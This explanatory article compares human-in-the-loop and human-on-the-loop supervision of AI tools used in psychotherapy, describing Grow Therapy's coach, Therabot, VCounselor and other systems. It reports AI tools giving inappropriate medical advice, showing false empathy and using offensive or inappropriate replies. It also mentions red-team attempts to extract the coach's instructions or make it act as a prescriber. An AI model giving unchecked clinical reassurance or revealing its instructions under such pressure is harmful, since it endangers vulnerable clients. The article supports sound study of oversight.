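# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs for AI assistance in psychotherapy

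## What the two designs are and how they differ

Human in the loop and human on the loop are two ways of supervising artificial intelligence (AI) that assists with psychotherapy. In a human-in-the-loop design, an AI output takes effect only after a clinician has approved, edited or chosen it. For example, a therapist might correct an AI-drafted message before her client sees it. In a human-on-the-loop design, the AI acts without prior approval while clinicians set its limits, monitor it and can step in. For example, a client might chat with an AI tool late at night, with an alert going to her therapist if the software detects talk of suicide.

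Psychotherapy treats mental disorders and distress mainly through conversation, usually in weekly sessions with a licensed clinician. Clients do much of the work outside sessions. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the approach behind most of the chatbots in this field, they examine their thoughts and practise new behaviour at home, without a therapist present. Between-session support is help that a client gets from an AI tool between appointments. The treating therapist is the licensed clinician responsible for that client's care, and is often not one of the staff who check the quality of a company's software.

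Most current tools run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to write fluent replies. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists hallucination, the production of plausible but false content, among their weaknesses. Older therapy chatbots carried less of this risk. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 purpose-built systems, that the earlier programs delivered scripted content, so careful content design controlled most of the risk. A language model writes its replies in response to the client, so nobody can check them before the conversation. A person has to review them either before they reach the client or afterwards.

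Therapy also depends on the relationship between client and therapist. The American psychologist Edward Bordin proposed in 1979 that the therapeutic alliance has three parts: agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks that serve those goals, and a bond between client and therapist. For a client with panic disorder, the goal might be to ride the underground again and the task to travel one stop a day. Her bond with the therapist is a large part of why she is willing to try. Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), a questionnaire that Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989. In the full version, the client or the therapist rates 36 statements, twelve for each part, on a seven-point scale. An AI tool that suggests homework or comforts a client at night can affect all three parts.

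### Where the phrases come from

The term "loop" probably comes from control engineering. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, cautiously trace it to control theory, in which a system repeatedly measures its own state and adjusts itself towards a target. A thermostat does this without human help. A ship steered by a helmsman depends on him to read the compass and correct the course, so he is literally in the loop. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, date the interest in such arrangements to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, and to Norbert Wiener's view that people need a way to observe an automatic system and act on what they see.

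The difference between the two phrases became morally important in the debate on autonomous weapons, where it bears on whether a use of force is lawful. The military guide *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a pilot in the loop, who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the engagement. A person on the loop monitors the system and can override it, but does not control it directly in real time. The appeal of on-the-loop control was speed. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, raised the question for hypersonic weapons, which leave commanders very little time to respond. The same debate produced the demand for "meaningful human control" and the objection, which also applies to medicine, that a person may know too little about an action for their authorisation to mean much.

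The reason for interest is different in psychotherapy. Human speed is fast enough for answering a client's message, but a therapist isn't always available to answer because she has other clients and needs to sleep.

European policy brought the terms into general use. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group set up by the European Commission, published ethics guidelines that named three forms of oversight. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats them in a footnote. Human in the loop means human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, described there as "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human on the loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor its operation. Human in command means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole,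 including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all. A clinic exercises command when it declines to offer a chatbot to clients with psychosis, as does a therapist who switches the tool off for one client. Human in command can be combined with either of the other two designs.

The two 2019 documents define human in the loop slightly differently. Kramer Levin's law firm summary *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* quotes the experts as defining it by "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". The Commission's footnote omits the words "the capability for". A therapist who could open any of her clients' chats and interrupt, but rarely does, might well be in the loop under the experts' wording, but she is not under the Commission's.

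### Three questions that separate the designs

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing the two designs by what would happen without the human, rather than by the spatial metaphor. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process cannot produce an output until that person contributes. A person is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux place the dividing line between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, while at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. In therapy, this difference determines whether a message goes out while the therapist is asleep.

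For clinical work the difference comes down to who directs the process, who reviews the outputs and when, and where clinical judgement comes in.

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Chatbot with no clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the process? | The clinician. The AI proposes, and each step waits for her decision. | The AI conducts each exchange within limits that clinicians set beforehand. The therapist can change its settings or switch it off. | The user's requests and the developer's design choices. |
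| Who reviews outputs, and when? | A clinician reviews every output before it takes effect. | Software checks all outputs. Clinicians read flagged and sampled ones, usually after the client has read them. | No clinician, at any time. Automatic filters may run. |
| Where does clinical judgement come in? | In each output, for this client on this day. | In the limits and alert thresholds, in the reading of alerts and samples, and in the next session. | In the design before launch, if the developer consulted clinicians at all. |

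The middle column covers a range of arrangements. Baum and Laux distinguish people who watch a system live and can stop it, people who review its past behaviour and correct its future behaviour, and people who set its boundaries in advance and revise them as they learn. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a working product that combines these roles. It is an AI coach for between-session support at Grow Therapy, an American company that connects clients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company and a fourth advises it. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication, adjust a treatment plan or guide a client through traumatic memories. Licensed clinicians on the quality staff read a selection of past conversations, chosen with the help of an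 automated evaluator, a separate language model that scores every conversation.

Grow Therapy's help page for therapists, *Coach*, states that nobody reads clients' conversations with the AI coach in real time. Another language model checks each client message for signs of danger as the conversation happens. Clinicians write the rules beforehand and review what happened afterward.

### One message at 11 p.m.

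A hypothetical client in CBT for panic disorder has been practising a standard exercise with her therapist. She brings on the sensations she fears, by breathing fast or running up stairs, and then lets them fade without trying to escape them. One night at 11 p.m., she writes to an AI tool that her heart is pounding, her hands are tingling and she thinks she is going to die.

In a human-in-the-loop design, the AI drafts a reply and the therapist reviews it before it is sent. Suppose a client sends a message during a panic attack at night. She receives nothing at first, or at most an automatic note confirming that her message has arrived and giving an emergency number. Panic attacks usually peak within minutes, so hers is over long before anyone reads about it. At eight the next morning, the therapist finds the message with a draft that assures the client her heart is healthy and suggests slow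 breathing. Though kind, the draft makes a medical claim that nobody has checked, and it works against the treatment, because the client is supposed to be learning that the sensations pass on their own. The therapist deletes the reassurance, writes instead that last night was a hard version of the exercise, and asks how long the worst of it lasted. The client gets the reply that morning, and the therapist knows exactly what the AI contributed because she reviewed and sent it herself.

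A clinic could shorten the wait to minutes by paying someone to approve drafts overnight. But the approver would probably not be the client's therapist, and might approve the reassurance if he hadn't read her notes first.

In a human-on-the-loop design like that of Grow Therapy's coach, the same message gets an immediate reply that no clinician reads first. While one language model writes the reply, a safety model checks her message for suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. What she receives depends on the result of that check.

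If the safety model finds nothing serious, the coach answers her, perhaps with a CBT technique and a suggestion to raise the episode with her therapist. The answer might fit her treatment, since the tool can have some information about the therapy. One sample reply in Scult and colleagues' paper refers to an exercise the client's provider had suggested. But the answer might also give the same misplaced reassurance as the draft, and this time she would read it during the attack.

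If the safety model takes "I am going to die" as a sign of danger, the system pauses the conversation and shows her the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The coach then stays off until her therapist decides whether to restore it. The company's reviewers found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that false alarms then fell and that detection of real danger did not get worse, but they give no figures for either.

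What the therapist knows on Wednesday morning depends on when she logs in, whether the system paused the chat, and which privacy setting the client chose. By default, she can open a summary of the conversation and every message in it, and her dashboard offers a preview for clients she is seeing that day. If the next appointment is on Friday, she may well not look until then. If the system paused the chat, she will find an alert in the dashboard when she logs in. Clients can also turn on a private mode, in which Grow Therapy shares only the messages that the system identifies as a possible safety concern. In that mode, the therapist would see nothing from a client's bad night unless the system flagged a message. Grow Therapy prepares clients for some of this with a script in its *Provider Resource Hub*, which has therapists tell them, "I'll be able to see some of what you share there".

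What the coach wrote largely determines whether the client is better off with a late answer or a quick one. The therapist is best placed to judge that, but may never read the message under the human-on-the-loop design.

### Why the label is a poor guide

Writers do not use the two labels consistently, and the same product can carry both. Scult and colleagues present Grow Therapy's coach as a human-on-the-loop system and argue at length against reviewing every output. One of them, Grow Therapy co-founder Manoj Kanagaraj, said in a June 2026 company press release that the strongest model "keeps a licensed therapist in the loop, as ours does". He presumably meant that a therapist is involved, which is how most people use the phrase in conversation. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce article uses the phrase similarly in describing Tee, the chatbot of the online therapy company Talkspace. When the software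 flags a risk, the conversation goes to a "human-in-the-loop live clinician", but the client and the chatbot have already been talking by then.

Academic usage is not much more consistent. Lazaros and colleagues first separate the two designs in the usual way, by whether human participation is necessary or optional. They then define human-in-the-loop AI as the overarching term for any system in which human input has an operational effect on development, deployment, supervision or governance. That definition makes human-on-the-loop a type of human-in-the-loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate "human in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but this is human in the loop under most other definitions. Other authors have added the terms human over, under, along and beside the loop.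 The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, that includes terminology for human oversight.

The review by Olisaeloka and colleagues shows what the confusion does to the evidence. Most of their 21 studies reported no human monitoring while clients used the chatbot. The few that did report it had arrangements with little in common:

- Therapists using ExpandXR, an augmented-reality tool for exposure exercises, watched throughout and could change the intensity or end the scenario.
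- Trained counsellors supervised the replies of a system named VCounselor in real time.
- Moderators of two other chatbots, Clare and Emohaa, monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content.

The reviewers call the trial of Therabot, a chatbot whose replies clinicians supervised in full, the "most rigorous" human-in-the-loop approach. Yet staff in that trial had to correct the chatbot thirteen times, for example after it gave inappropriate medical advice, which suggests that participants had already received the messages. Elsewhere the reviewers use "human in the loop" for any protocol in which clinicians or trained staff review conversations to detect harmful output or distress. Readers can't tell from the label whether human involvement made these chatbots safer, because it covers both people who could stop a message and people who could only correct it after it was sent.

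Part of the difficulty is that designs vary independently in how many outputs a clinician reads and in whether she reads them before or after they take effect. Scult and colleagues use the number of outputs, defining human in the loop as a design in which an expert reviews every one. Therabot meets this definition, but it does not meet Baum and Laux's if its clinicians read the messages only after participants had received them, because the messages would then have gone out whether or not anyone read them.

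Timing is the better criterion for therapy because a clinician cannot take back a message once the client has read it. A clinician who reviews messages before they are sent can delete bad advice before the client sees it. If the review happens after sending, the clinician can only correct the advice or follow up, and by then the client may have acted on it. Reading every message within the hour is better than reading one in a hundred at the end of the month, but in both cases the advice has already reached the client. For Baum and Laux, the distinguishing feature is whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect.

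The two designs differ in what the client receives when the therapist does nothing. In a human-in-the-loop design, the client receives no reply unless the therapist acts. A tool that holds each reply for ten minutes and then sends it unless the therapist objects is therefore human-on-the-loop, even if it is marketed otherwise. The therapist has a chance to review each reply before it is sent, but the client receives it even if the therapist never looks at it.

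Few products use only one design, so each kind of output has to be classified separately. Grow Therapy's coach sends its ordinary replies without approval, but after a safety pause it cannot resume until the treating therapist restores access, so that decision is human-in-the-loop. The same therapist might use another program to draft her session notes, which enter the record only when she signs them.

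These definitions don't address how carefully a person reads, so a therapist who approves every draft without looking is still in the loop under any of the stricter ones. Baum and Laux say that such a therapist provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-prepared supervisor who can stop the system may protect people better.

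## The case for a clinician approving each output

People who want a clinician to approve each output expect the therapist to read the draft with a particular client in mind, correct what is wrong and take responsibility for the rest. They do not defend approving drafts unread, which gives clients little protection.

Suppose a client with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) writes to ask whether she could have left the stove on. A language model might well tell her, as a friend would, that it is almost certainly off. Her therapist would not, because she asks such questions forty times a week, and each answer calms her for an hour but strengthens the habit of asking. The reassurance contains no false statement, but it is wrong for this client because it goes against the plan she and her therapist made. Defenders of approval think that therapy consists largely of judgements like this one. In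 the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a work group of psychologists argues more generally that AI finds patterns in data, while a therapist has to understand one person in one setting, and that the two can look alike from outside.

The second part of the argument is that a language model's mistakes are as well written as its good advice. Old scripted chatbots usually failed by giving an irrelevant answer, so the client could see that something had gone wrong. The work group regards plausible but harmful recommendations as a characteristic failure of these systems, and it cites research by Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues in which models showed poor collaboration and false empathy even when instructed to follow evidence-based therapy. A client in distress will find these failures hard to notice, so defenders of approval want someone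 with training to read the reply first.

The third part concerns responsibility. A clinician can lose her licence, and a client who has been harmed can complain about her to a board, but no board licenses chatbots. The work group writes that even software with a full transcript of the therapy has "nothing at stake in what happens next". It adds that clinicians also feel responsible, and that this feeling weakens as they get used to accepting what the software produces.

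These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. The argument from individual judgement favours review by the treating therapist, since a stranger on a night shift would not know the client's circumstances. The argument from fluent error favours review before sending, but the reviewer reads the same smooth prose as the client and may miss the error too. Research on vigilance bears on how often she would notice. The argument from responsibility shows only that some clinician must be answerable. It supports approval of every output only if nobody can properly answer for words she has not seen, yet senior clinicians already answer for trainees whose sessions they never attended. A defender of approval would reply that a trainee has a conscience and a career to protect. That is a fair difference, but it may justify closer supervision without justifying approval of every sentence.

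### What the leading statements ask for

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* asked several experts whether there must always be a human in the loop. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist at Harvard, answered, "A human being must always be in the loop." His two main reasons are that nobody has shown that an AI system can evaluate its own workings without bias, and that, to the best of his understanding, no study of real outcomes has yet shown AI to be effective and safe in mental health care. He concludes that human experts outside the AI intervention should assess its outcomes, and that AI should always augment clinical judgement and never operate independently of it.

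The second reason is open to some dispute. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop the chatbot Therabot, answers the same question in the same publication and describes the results of his trial as strong. But he points out that staff monitored the trial, so it could not show that the chatbot was safe on its own. Jacobson also wants a human in the loop for now.

Kleinman says nothing about approving individual outputs. An outside expert who assesses outcomes might not read any client's messages until months later. His demand that AI never operate independently of clinical judgement would rule out an unsupervised chatbot, but it might allow a coach that works within a clinician's settings, depending on how much independence he has in mind. The Academy's own background text is clearer and less strict, because a clinician could fill the role it describes without approving any messages. For a language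 model meant as therapy, the human in the loop is a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and manages any adverse events.

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* in 2025. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, an APA division, the guidance requires psychologists to keep decision-making authority with humans, and using a more sophisticated tool does not reduce the need for oversight. It also makes practices responsible for ensuring that their clinicians know how to monitor AI tools with patient safety in mind. Diagnoses and treatment plans are decisions, so keeping authority over them means approving them. It is less clear what the guidance requires when a chatbot suggests that a client go for a walk. The duty to monitor suggests that the APA expects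 some tools to run without sign-off on each reply.

The Society's report, published in September 2026, is more specific. Its work group recommends four practices:

- Psychologists should reason independently before they consult an AI model, whenever that is feasible.
- They should verify what the model produces.
- They should protect confidentiality when they handle data.
- They should review AI-assisted documentation before it enters a record.

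The last of these fits the strict sense of human in the loop, as does the group's view that a system is not functioning as a clinical tool if it produces a diagnosis or a judgement of risk with no human in the loop. The standard is different for support between sessions. In the section on clinical practice, the group welcomes AI that coaches clients in skills, guides exposure exercises and gives feedback in real time, provided that a psychologist or other mental health professional has "prescribed and monitored" its use. A clinician cannot approve real-time feedback before the client receives it. The work group describes its report as neither APA policy nor a practice guideline, so it is not binding.

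Ruan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, come closest to requiring a clinician to approve each output. They call the human in the loop a "non-negotiable default", want legislators to require it for all high-risk clinical decisions, and would prohibit autonomous therapeutic AI. They would also ban AI from responding to a crisis by itself and send its alerts to a human professional. But their requirement covers clinical decisions, and readers still have to work out which outputs count as one.

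The professional statements support clinician approval of diagnoses, risk judgements, plans and records, but are less strict about conversation. Anyone who wants a clinician to approve every message has to rely on the arguments for approval, or on the state laws that require it for some uses.

### Suggested wording

Approval can take three forms. In the one that gives the clinician the most control, she writes the reply herself. She reads the client's message and starts a reply, the AI suggests a phrase or an idea, and she uses, changes or ignores it. The client sees nothing until she sends the reply.

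An early test of this arrangement used HAILEY, a program for people who offer each other support online. For *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) recruited 300 peer supporters from TalkLife, a large platform where people write about their troubles and other users answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to write replies alone or with HAILEY's help, and gave both groups basic training in empathy. HAILEY suggested sentences to add to a reply or to replace ones already there. In one example, a person writes that work is getting more stressful by the day, and the supporter begins with "Don't worry!" HAILEY suggests replacing that with "It must be a real struggle!"

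Other TalkLife users compared replies written with and without AI assistance. They found the AI-assisted reply more empathic in about 47% of comparisons and the unassisted reply in about 37%, with the rest tied. The paper's best-known figure, a 19.6% increase in empathy, comes from software the researchers had built to score empathy in text. Among supporters who said they found it hard to give support, the increase was 38.9%.

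The software score deserves less weight than the human comparison because the researchers had trained HAILEY's underlying model to do well on that kind of measure. The human comparison showed a modest preference. The experiment took place away from the live site, so no distressed person received the replies, and it left out posts about suicide and self-harm, the hardest cases. The participants were volunteers without clinical training. If the people who struggled most gained the most, trained therapists might gain less, but the study could not test this.

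The randomised comparison has a more basic limit as evidence in the dispute over approval, because it compared people with AI to people without it. It gives some reason to think that AI can improve what a person writes, but it can't show how much the person improved on the AI's suggestions or how many bad ones she stopped.

Developers have since built tools for therapists themselves. *coTherapist* (Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a small language model that answers clinicians' questions and never talks to clients. A therapist might ask how to grade an exposure exercise for a client who fears lifts. The system turns her question into a plan, then searches a collection of therapy manuals, textbooks and guidelines for relevant passages. It drafts an answer, checks the draft for factual errors and signs of crisis, revises it if necessary and sends her the result. The web application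 can display the sources, so she can check a doubtful claim before relying on it.

Adhikary and colleagues had five licensed clinical psychologists and fifteen psychology students rate answers from one to five, without knowing which version of the system had produced them. coTherapist averaged 4.2 for accuracy and 3.8 for safety and trustworthiness, while the researchers' second-best version averaged 2.1 and 2.6. In a separate test of therapist-like behaviour, scored from zero to four, coTherapist received 3.2 and human answers 3.5, but another language model did the scoring.

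The gap between the two versions is large, and the system is small enough to run on a clinic's own computers, so sensitive questions can stay there. But most of the raters were students, and improving on an earlier version of the same system is an easy standard to meet. No therapist used the answers to treat a client during the evaluation, so it provides no evidence on whether clinicians notice wrong answers. The researchers would restrict coTherapist to low-risk supervision and to recalling treatment protocols.

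A therapist can judge a suggestion better if she knows where it came from. Ruan and colleagues make this a condition of use, arguing that a recommendation is not clinically valid if no clinician can understand and defend it. In *Psy-Copilot*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to provide this information with a graph that pairs counselling conversations with step-by-step notes on the reasoning behind them. Such displays can help, but an explanation may not match what produced the answer and could make a bad suggestion more persuasive. A therapist can check a passage from a named manual more easily than an explanation of this kind.

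### Drafts that the clinician edits

In the more common arrangement, the AI writes the first draft. For a session note, software transcribes the conversation and produces a summary, which the therapist checks against her memory, corrects and signs. For a treatment plan, the software might work from the client's history and questionnaires. Ruan and colleagues imagine a system that reads a depressed patient's records, lab results and intake forms, compares them with the research literature and gives the clinician a short brief on risks, other possible conditions and treatment options. She reads the brief beforehand and spends the session on the patient. She still makes the final assessment of the patient's problems, and she and the patient choose the treatment together.

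Approval has its clearest advantage for notes and treatment plans, because neither is urgent and an error in either can influence care for years. For example, a draft note might state that the client denied any suicidal thoughts, because notes usually contain such a line, even though the therapist never asked. The next clinician to open the file would take it as evidence that someone had checked. The therapist is the only professional who was in the room, and if she reads the draft properly, she can delete the sentence and ask the question at the next appointment.

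Omissions are harder to catch because, as the Society's work group observes, a psychologist cannot see what is missing from an AI summary unless she already knows what should be there. The group therefore tells clinicians to think first and consult the model afterwards, and objects to treating AI material as a draft that needs light editing. It also wants summaries to link each statement to its source passage in the chart or transcript.

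The advice is sound, but a therapist who forms her own view of the case, reads the AI's version and then follows the links has done much of the work herself, so the draft saves her less than it was supposed to. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge the danger and ask for interfaces that keep checking from becoming a burden. Little research in mental health shows how well any of this works. The work group says the study of AI decision support in the field is in its infancy, and cites a review by Auf and colleagues that found a lack of studies on how and when clinicians should fit such tools into their work.

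### Conversation with a clinician watching

In the third arrangement, the AI speaks directly to the client while a clinician monitors the conversation and can stop it. Strictly speaking, this is usually a human-on-the-loop design, because each reply goes out unless the clinician intervenes. Supporters of approval often count it as human-in-the-loop because a professional is present for every sentence.

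VCounselor is a talking cartoon figure that runs on a language model with added psychological knowledge. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (*VCounselor*, 2024) tested it on 18 volunteers aged 20 to 25 who had sought help for psychological problems but had no diagnosis. Six groups of three each talked to a different version, with or without the cartoon figure and with more or less specialised knowledge. One professional counsellor with three years' experience monitored every conversation in full for safety.

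Participants who used the full system averaged 18.7 on a satisfaction scale that runs from 3 to 21, compared with 7.0 for those who typed to an ordinary language model. Each group had only three people, so this is weak evidence at best.

Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the counsellor watching the conversations ever stepped in, or what would have been grounds for doing so. Some participants who used one of the weaker versions told the researchers afterwards that its questions had offended them. Three other counsellors later assessed VCounselor's conversations and judged its verbal strategies inappropriate in 24% of cases. A person watching for danger will presumably let a clumsy or unhelpful reply go by, since interrupting has its own drawbacks. A person approving each reply before it was sent could have changed it.

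ExpandXR gives the clinician more to do. Its inventor, the psychiatrist Arash Javanbakht, describes it in Psychiatric Times' *AI and Augmented Reality* (2025), and the name comes from the programme entry for his conference talk, AWE's *Unreal that Feels Real* (2026). The patient wears a headset that adds lifelike digital people to the real room, so a clinic can become a grocery shop or a police station. The therapist stays with the patient and runs the scene from a computer, deciding who walks in, how close they stand and whether they smile or frown.

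The therapist can also control what the characters say, in one of two ways. In the first, he types a line and an AI voice speaks it. This is a very strict form of human in the loop, because the patient hears only what the therapist has written. In the second, he gives an AI-driven character a role and lets it talk freely. Javanbakht describes asking such a character to become more agitated while a firefighter practised calming it down. The character began to yell and demanded that the firefighter leave the room, in words generated by the software.

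In one of his cases, Javanbakht used both modes. A detective with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) avoided anything connected with her work, and needed six sessions before she could tolerate one digital officer in the room. In her first exchange with a virtual officer, Javanbakht typed the officer's lines. Later she talked to a friendly AI-driven colleague, and he credits that conversation with helping her return to work part-time. He gave up control over the wording only after seeing how she coped, and he stayed in the room so he could end the scene if necessary.

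The evidence so far is thin. These are an inventor's accounts of his own patients, and his employer, Wayne State University, owns the patent. The completed trial he cites used digital spiders, so it did not test conversation. According to the trial database PlainTrial, a study of ExpandXR for social anxiety began in February 2026, aims to enrol 45 people and should finish in March 2028. It will compare exposure with no interaction, scripted interaction and fully customised interaction.

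Watching a session live takes a clinician's full attention throughout, so it saves no time. It makes sense when the AI supplies something the therapist can't, such as a simulated crowded restaurant. The case is weaker for a system like VCounselor, because the counsellor watching could hold the conversation herself.

### The client who writes at night

All three arrangements require a clinician to be available. Critics object that a client who panics at 11 p.m. may therefore get no reply, and that a rule that withholds help when it is most needed is hardly safe. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider human review of conversations ideal for handling crises, but doubt that manual review of every interaction can scale beyond trials.

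Defenders of approval can answer that a client who needs help at night does not necessarily need treatment then. She can call a crisis line, turn to a friend, or do an exercise her therapist chose in advance, and treatment can wait until the therapist is available. The Academy makes a similar distinction in its background text, suggesting that a language model offered as therapy would need a clinician, while one that serves as a friend or companion might need much less oversight. Zhang and colleagues also relied on this distinction when they limited VCounselor to people without a diagnosis so that it would not strictly count as psychotherapy.

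The reply is convincing for material that a clinician has approved in advance. A therapist could record a two-minute message reminding a client with panic disorder that the sensations will pass and that she doesn't have to fight them. Software could offer it at any hour, and every word would still be the therapist's. But a recording can't respond to what the client writes, so it wouldn't help if she wrote one night about her husband instead of her panic symptoms.

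The reply is much weaker for conversation that a model writes as it goes. A reassuring sentence can undo the week's work for a client with OCD, whether the company calls its product therapy or companionship. Zhang and colleagues concede that conversations outside strict psychotherapy may still affect a person's psychological state. The Academy's text likewise says that companions would still raise safety questions, especially with children and people who have severe mental illness. Several of the uses that the Society's work group recommends between sessions, such as guided work on a client's thoughts, are ordinary parts of CBT.

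If a clinician must approve each output, some clients will get a recording or a telephone number when they wanted an answer. That may be the right choice for a client whose condition means a bad answer could do serious harm. It is harder to defend for someone with mild anxiety who would then turn to a general-purpose chatbot, where no clinician has set any limits and the client's therapist may never hear about the conversation.

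## The case for supervising the system instead of each output

Supporters of human-on-the-loop supervision think clinicians protect clients better by setting a system's limits and reading the conversations most likely to have gone wrong than by approving every reply. They say that when clinicians approve every reply, most of their attention goes to replies that were fine, and help arrives after the client no longer needs it.

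Scult and colleagues make the fullest case for supervising the system. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. A therapist who approves drafts from a poor system stays busy correcting them. As the system improves, she has less to correct, and her job becomes watching for occasional mistakes. If one draft in 200 contains a serious error, she may reach it at the end of a full day of sessions, when a long run of good drafts has led her to expect another. Defenders of approving each draft can reply that a message to a client she knows holds her attention better than the instruments people watched in the early vigilance experiments.

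Client demand is another argument for supervising the system. When Grow Therapy surveyed 553 of its clients, about a quarter said they had tried AI for their mental health, often because they were upset and couldn't wait for the next session. In a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, reported by WBUR (2026), 16% of American adults had used AI tools for their mental health in the past year. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a Grow Therapy white paper (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026), gives a much higher figure of nearly half of adults who use chatbots. That figure seems to come from research on people with mental health conditions, who are more likely to want such help.

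The white paper notes that a client in weekly therapy spends 167 hours of the week without her therapist. It argues that if she is going to consult an AI in that time, it is better for her to use one whose conversations her therapist can read. A tool that has to wait for a therapist to approve each reply can't compete with a general chatbot that answers at once.

Clinicians' attention is also scarce. Grow Therapy's coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or more than a thousand a day. Scult and colleagues want clinicians to read the conversations that software marks as doubtful and use what they learn to improve the whole system.

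### Rodman's argument from medicine

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a centre affiliated with Harvard Medical School, made a similar case for medicine in general at a University of Pennsylvania symposium in 2025. According to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, he argued that human-in-the-loop systems can erode doctors' skills, waste their time and scale badly. He also rejected systems that leave people out altogether. He wants AI to do what it is good at while people keep supervisory control.

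His main evidence is that a doctor using AI often does worse than the AI alone. He said his two randomised trials showed that an AI system "doesn't inherently improve that human's performance", and that other researchers found the same in breast imaging and chest X-rays. If he is right, a doctor who must approve each output may sometimes replace good advice with worse advice. Penn LDI's account also cites a study at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles that rated 77% of an AI system's treatment recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions.

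This evidence transfers poorly to therapy. A scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, so researchers can count how often a doctor changes a correct answer to a wrong one. They have no correct answer to check against when a therapist writes to a client who is having a panic attack. Rodman is also a visiting researcher at Google, and one of his examples was a Google system that interviews patients.

Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew suddenly had to take over. In its account, Penn LDI mistakenly describes the pilots as overruling the autopilot, and uses the crash to illustrate the danger of overruling a machine. The crash better illustrates the danger of making supervisors step in suddenly, which is a risk of human-on-the-loop designs.

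As a condition of his proposal, Rodman said that developers "must deploy a human in the loop system first" and improve it until they can safely move to lighter supervision. Scult and colleagues describe tests by therapists and a pilot with clients, but no stage at which clinicians approved the coach's replies. If there was no such stage, Grow Therapy skipped the step that Rodman thinks makes lighter supervision safe.

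### Limits and tests before release

Scult and colleagues divide the coach's supervision into three layers. The first is the work that clinicians do before any client uses the tool, which starts with defining what it may and may not do. The psychologists' instructions tell the coach not to diagnose, give medication advice, do trauma work or intervene in a crisis. It offers skills from CBT and from related approaches such as dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions, and motivational interviewing, which helps them find their own reasons to change. For subjects such as relationships or substance use, it retrieves additional guidance that psychologists wrote. If a client asks for something outside its role, it reminds her that it is an AI coach and gives her a link for messaging her therapist.

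In practice, coaching is hard to distinguish from treatment. In one of the paper's mock conversations, a student feels like a failure with any grade below an A. The coach asks what getting a B would say about the student, and later suggests exploring the pattern with the provider. The automated evaluator rates the conversation as good on every measure and praises the coach for cognitive restructuring, a central CBT technique in which people examine the meaning and accuracy of a distressing thought. Scult and colleagues call such exchanges skill practice and reflection, but a CBT therapist would ask much the same question in a session. Their case for lighter supervision is easier to accept if the coach does less than therapy, and this example makes that doubtful.

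The company tests each new version on simulated clients before releasing it. Because a risk may emerge slowly, the tests run over many messages. In one, the client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he has been taking more medication than prescribed. A separate language model scores the coach's replies against a rubric that clinicians wrote, and the company compares a sample of those scores with human ratings. Other tests check that the coach doesn't raise an alarm over harmless remarks.

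Engineers and clinicians also try to trick the coach into revealing its instructions or acting as a prescriber, and an outside security firm runs its own attacks. A version that passes then goes into use alongside the current one, so the company can compare their quality scores, safety records and effects on clients. This programme mostly finds failures that somebody thought to test for. Clinicians were reading real conversations when they found the two problems that the paper describes in detail.

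### Checks during the conversation

The second layer is the safety model that checks each message as the client writes. It uses the context as well as the words, since "this job is killing me" usually means something different from "I want it to be over".

The response depends on how serious the concern is. If a client describes fights with her partner, the coach may ask whether she feels safe at home and encourage her to turn to people she trusts. If she mentions trouble with drinking, it may offer information and suggest that she tell her therapist. Active suicidal thoughts, self-harm or signs of danger trigger the pause and the alert to her therapist.

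No person is involved until the therapist reads that alert. Grow Therapy's *Use Coach in the iOS mobile app* tells clients that the coach is not a crisis tool. A social worker quoted in the company's launch statement says she also warns her clients not to use it when they feel unsafe. Some will anyway, which is presumably why the company built the check.

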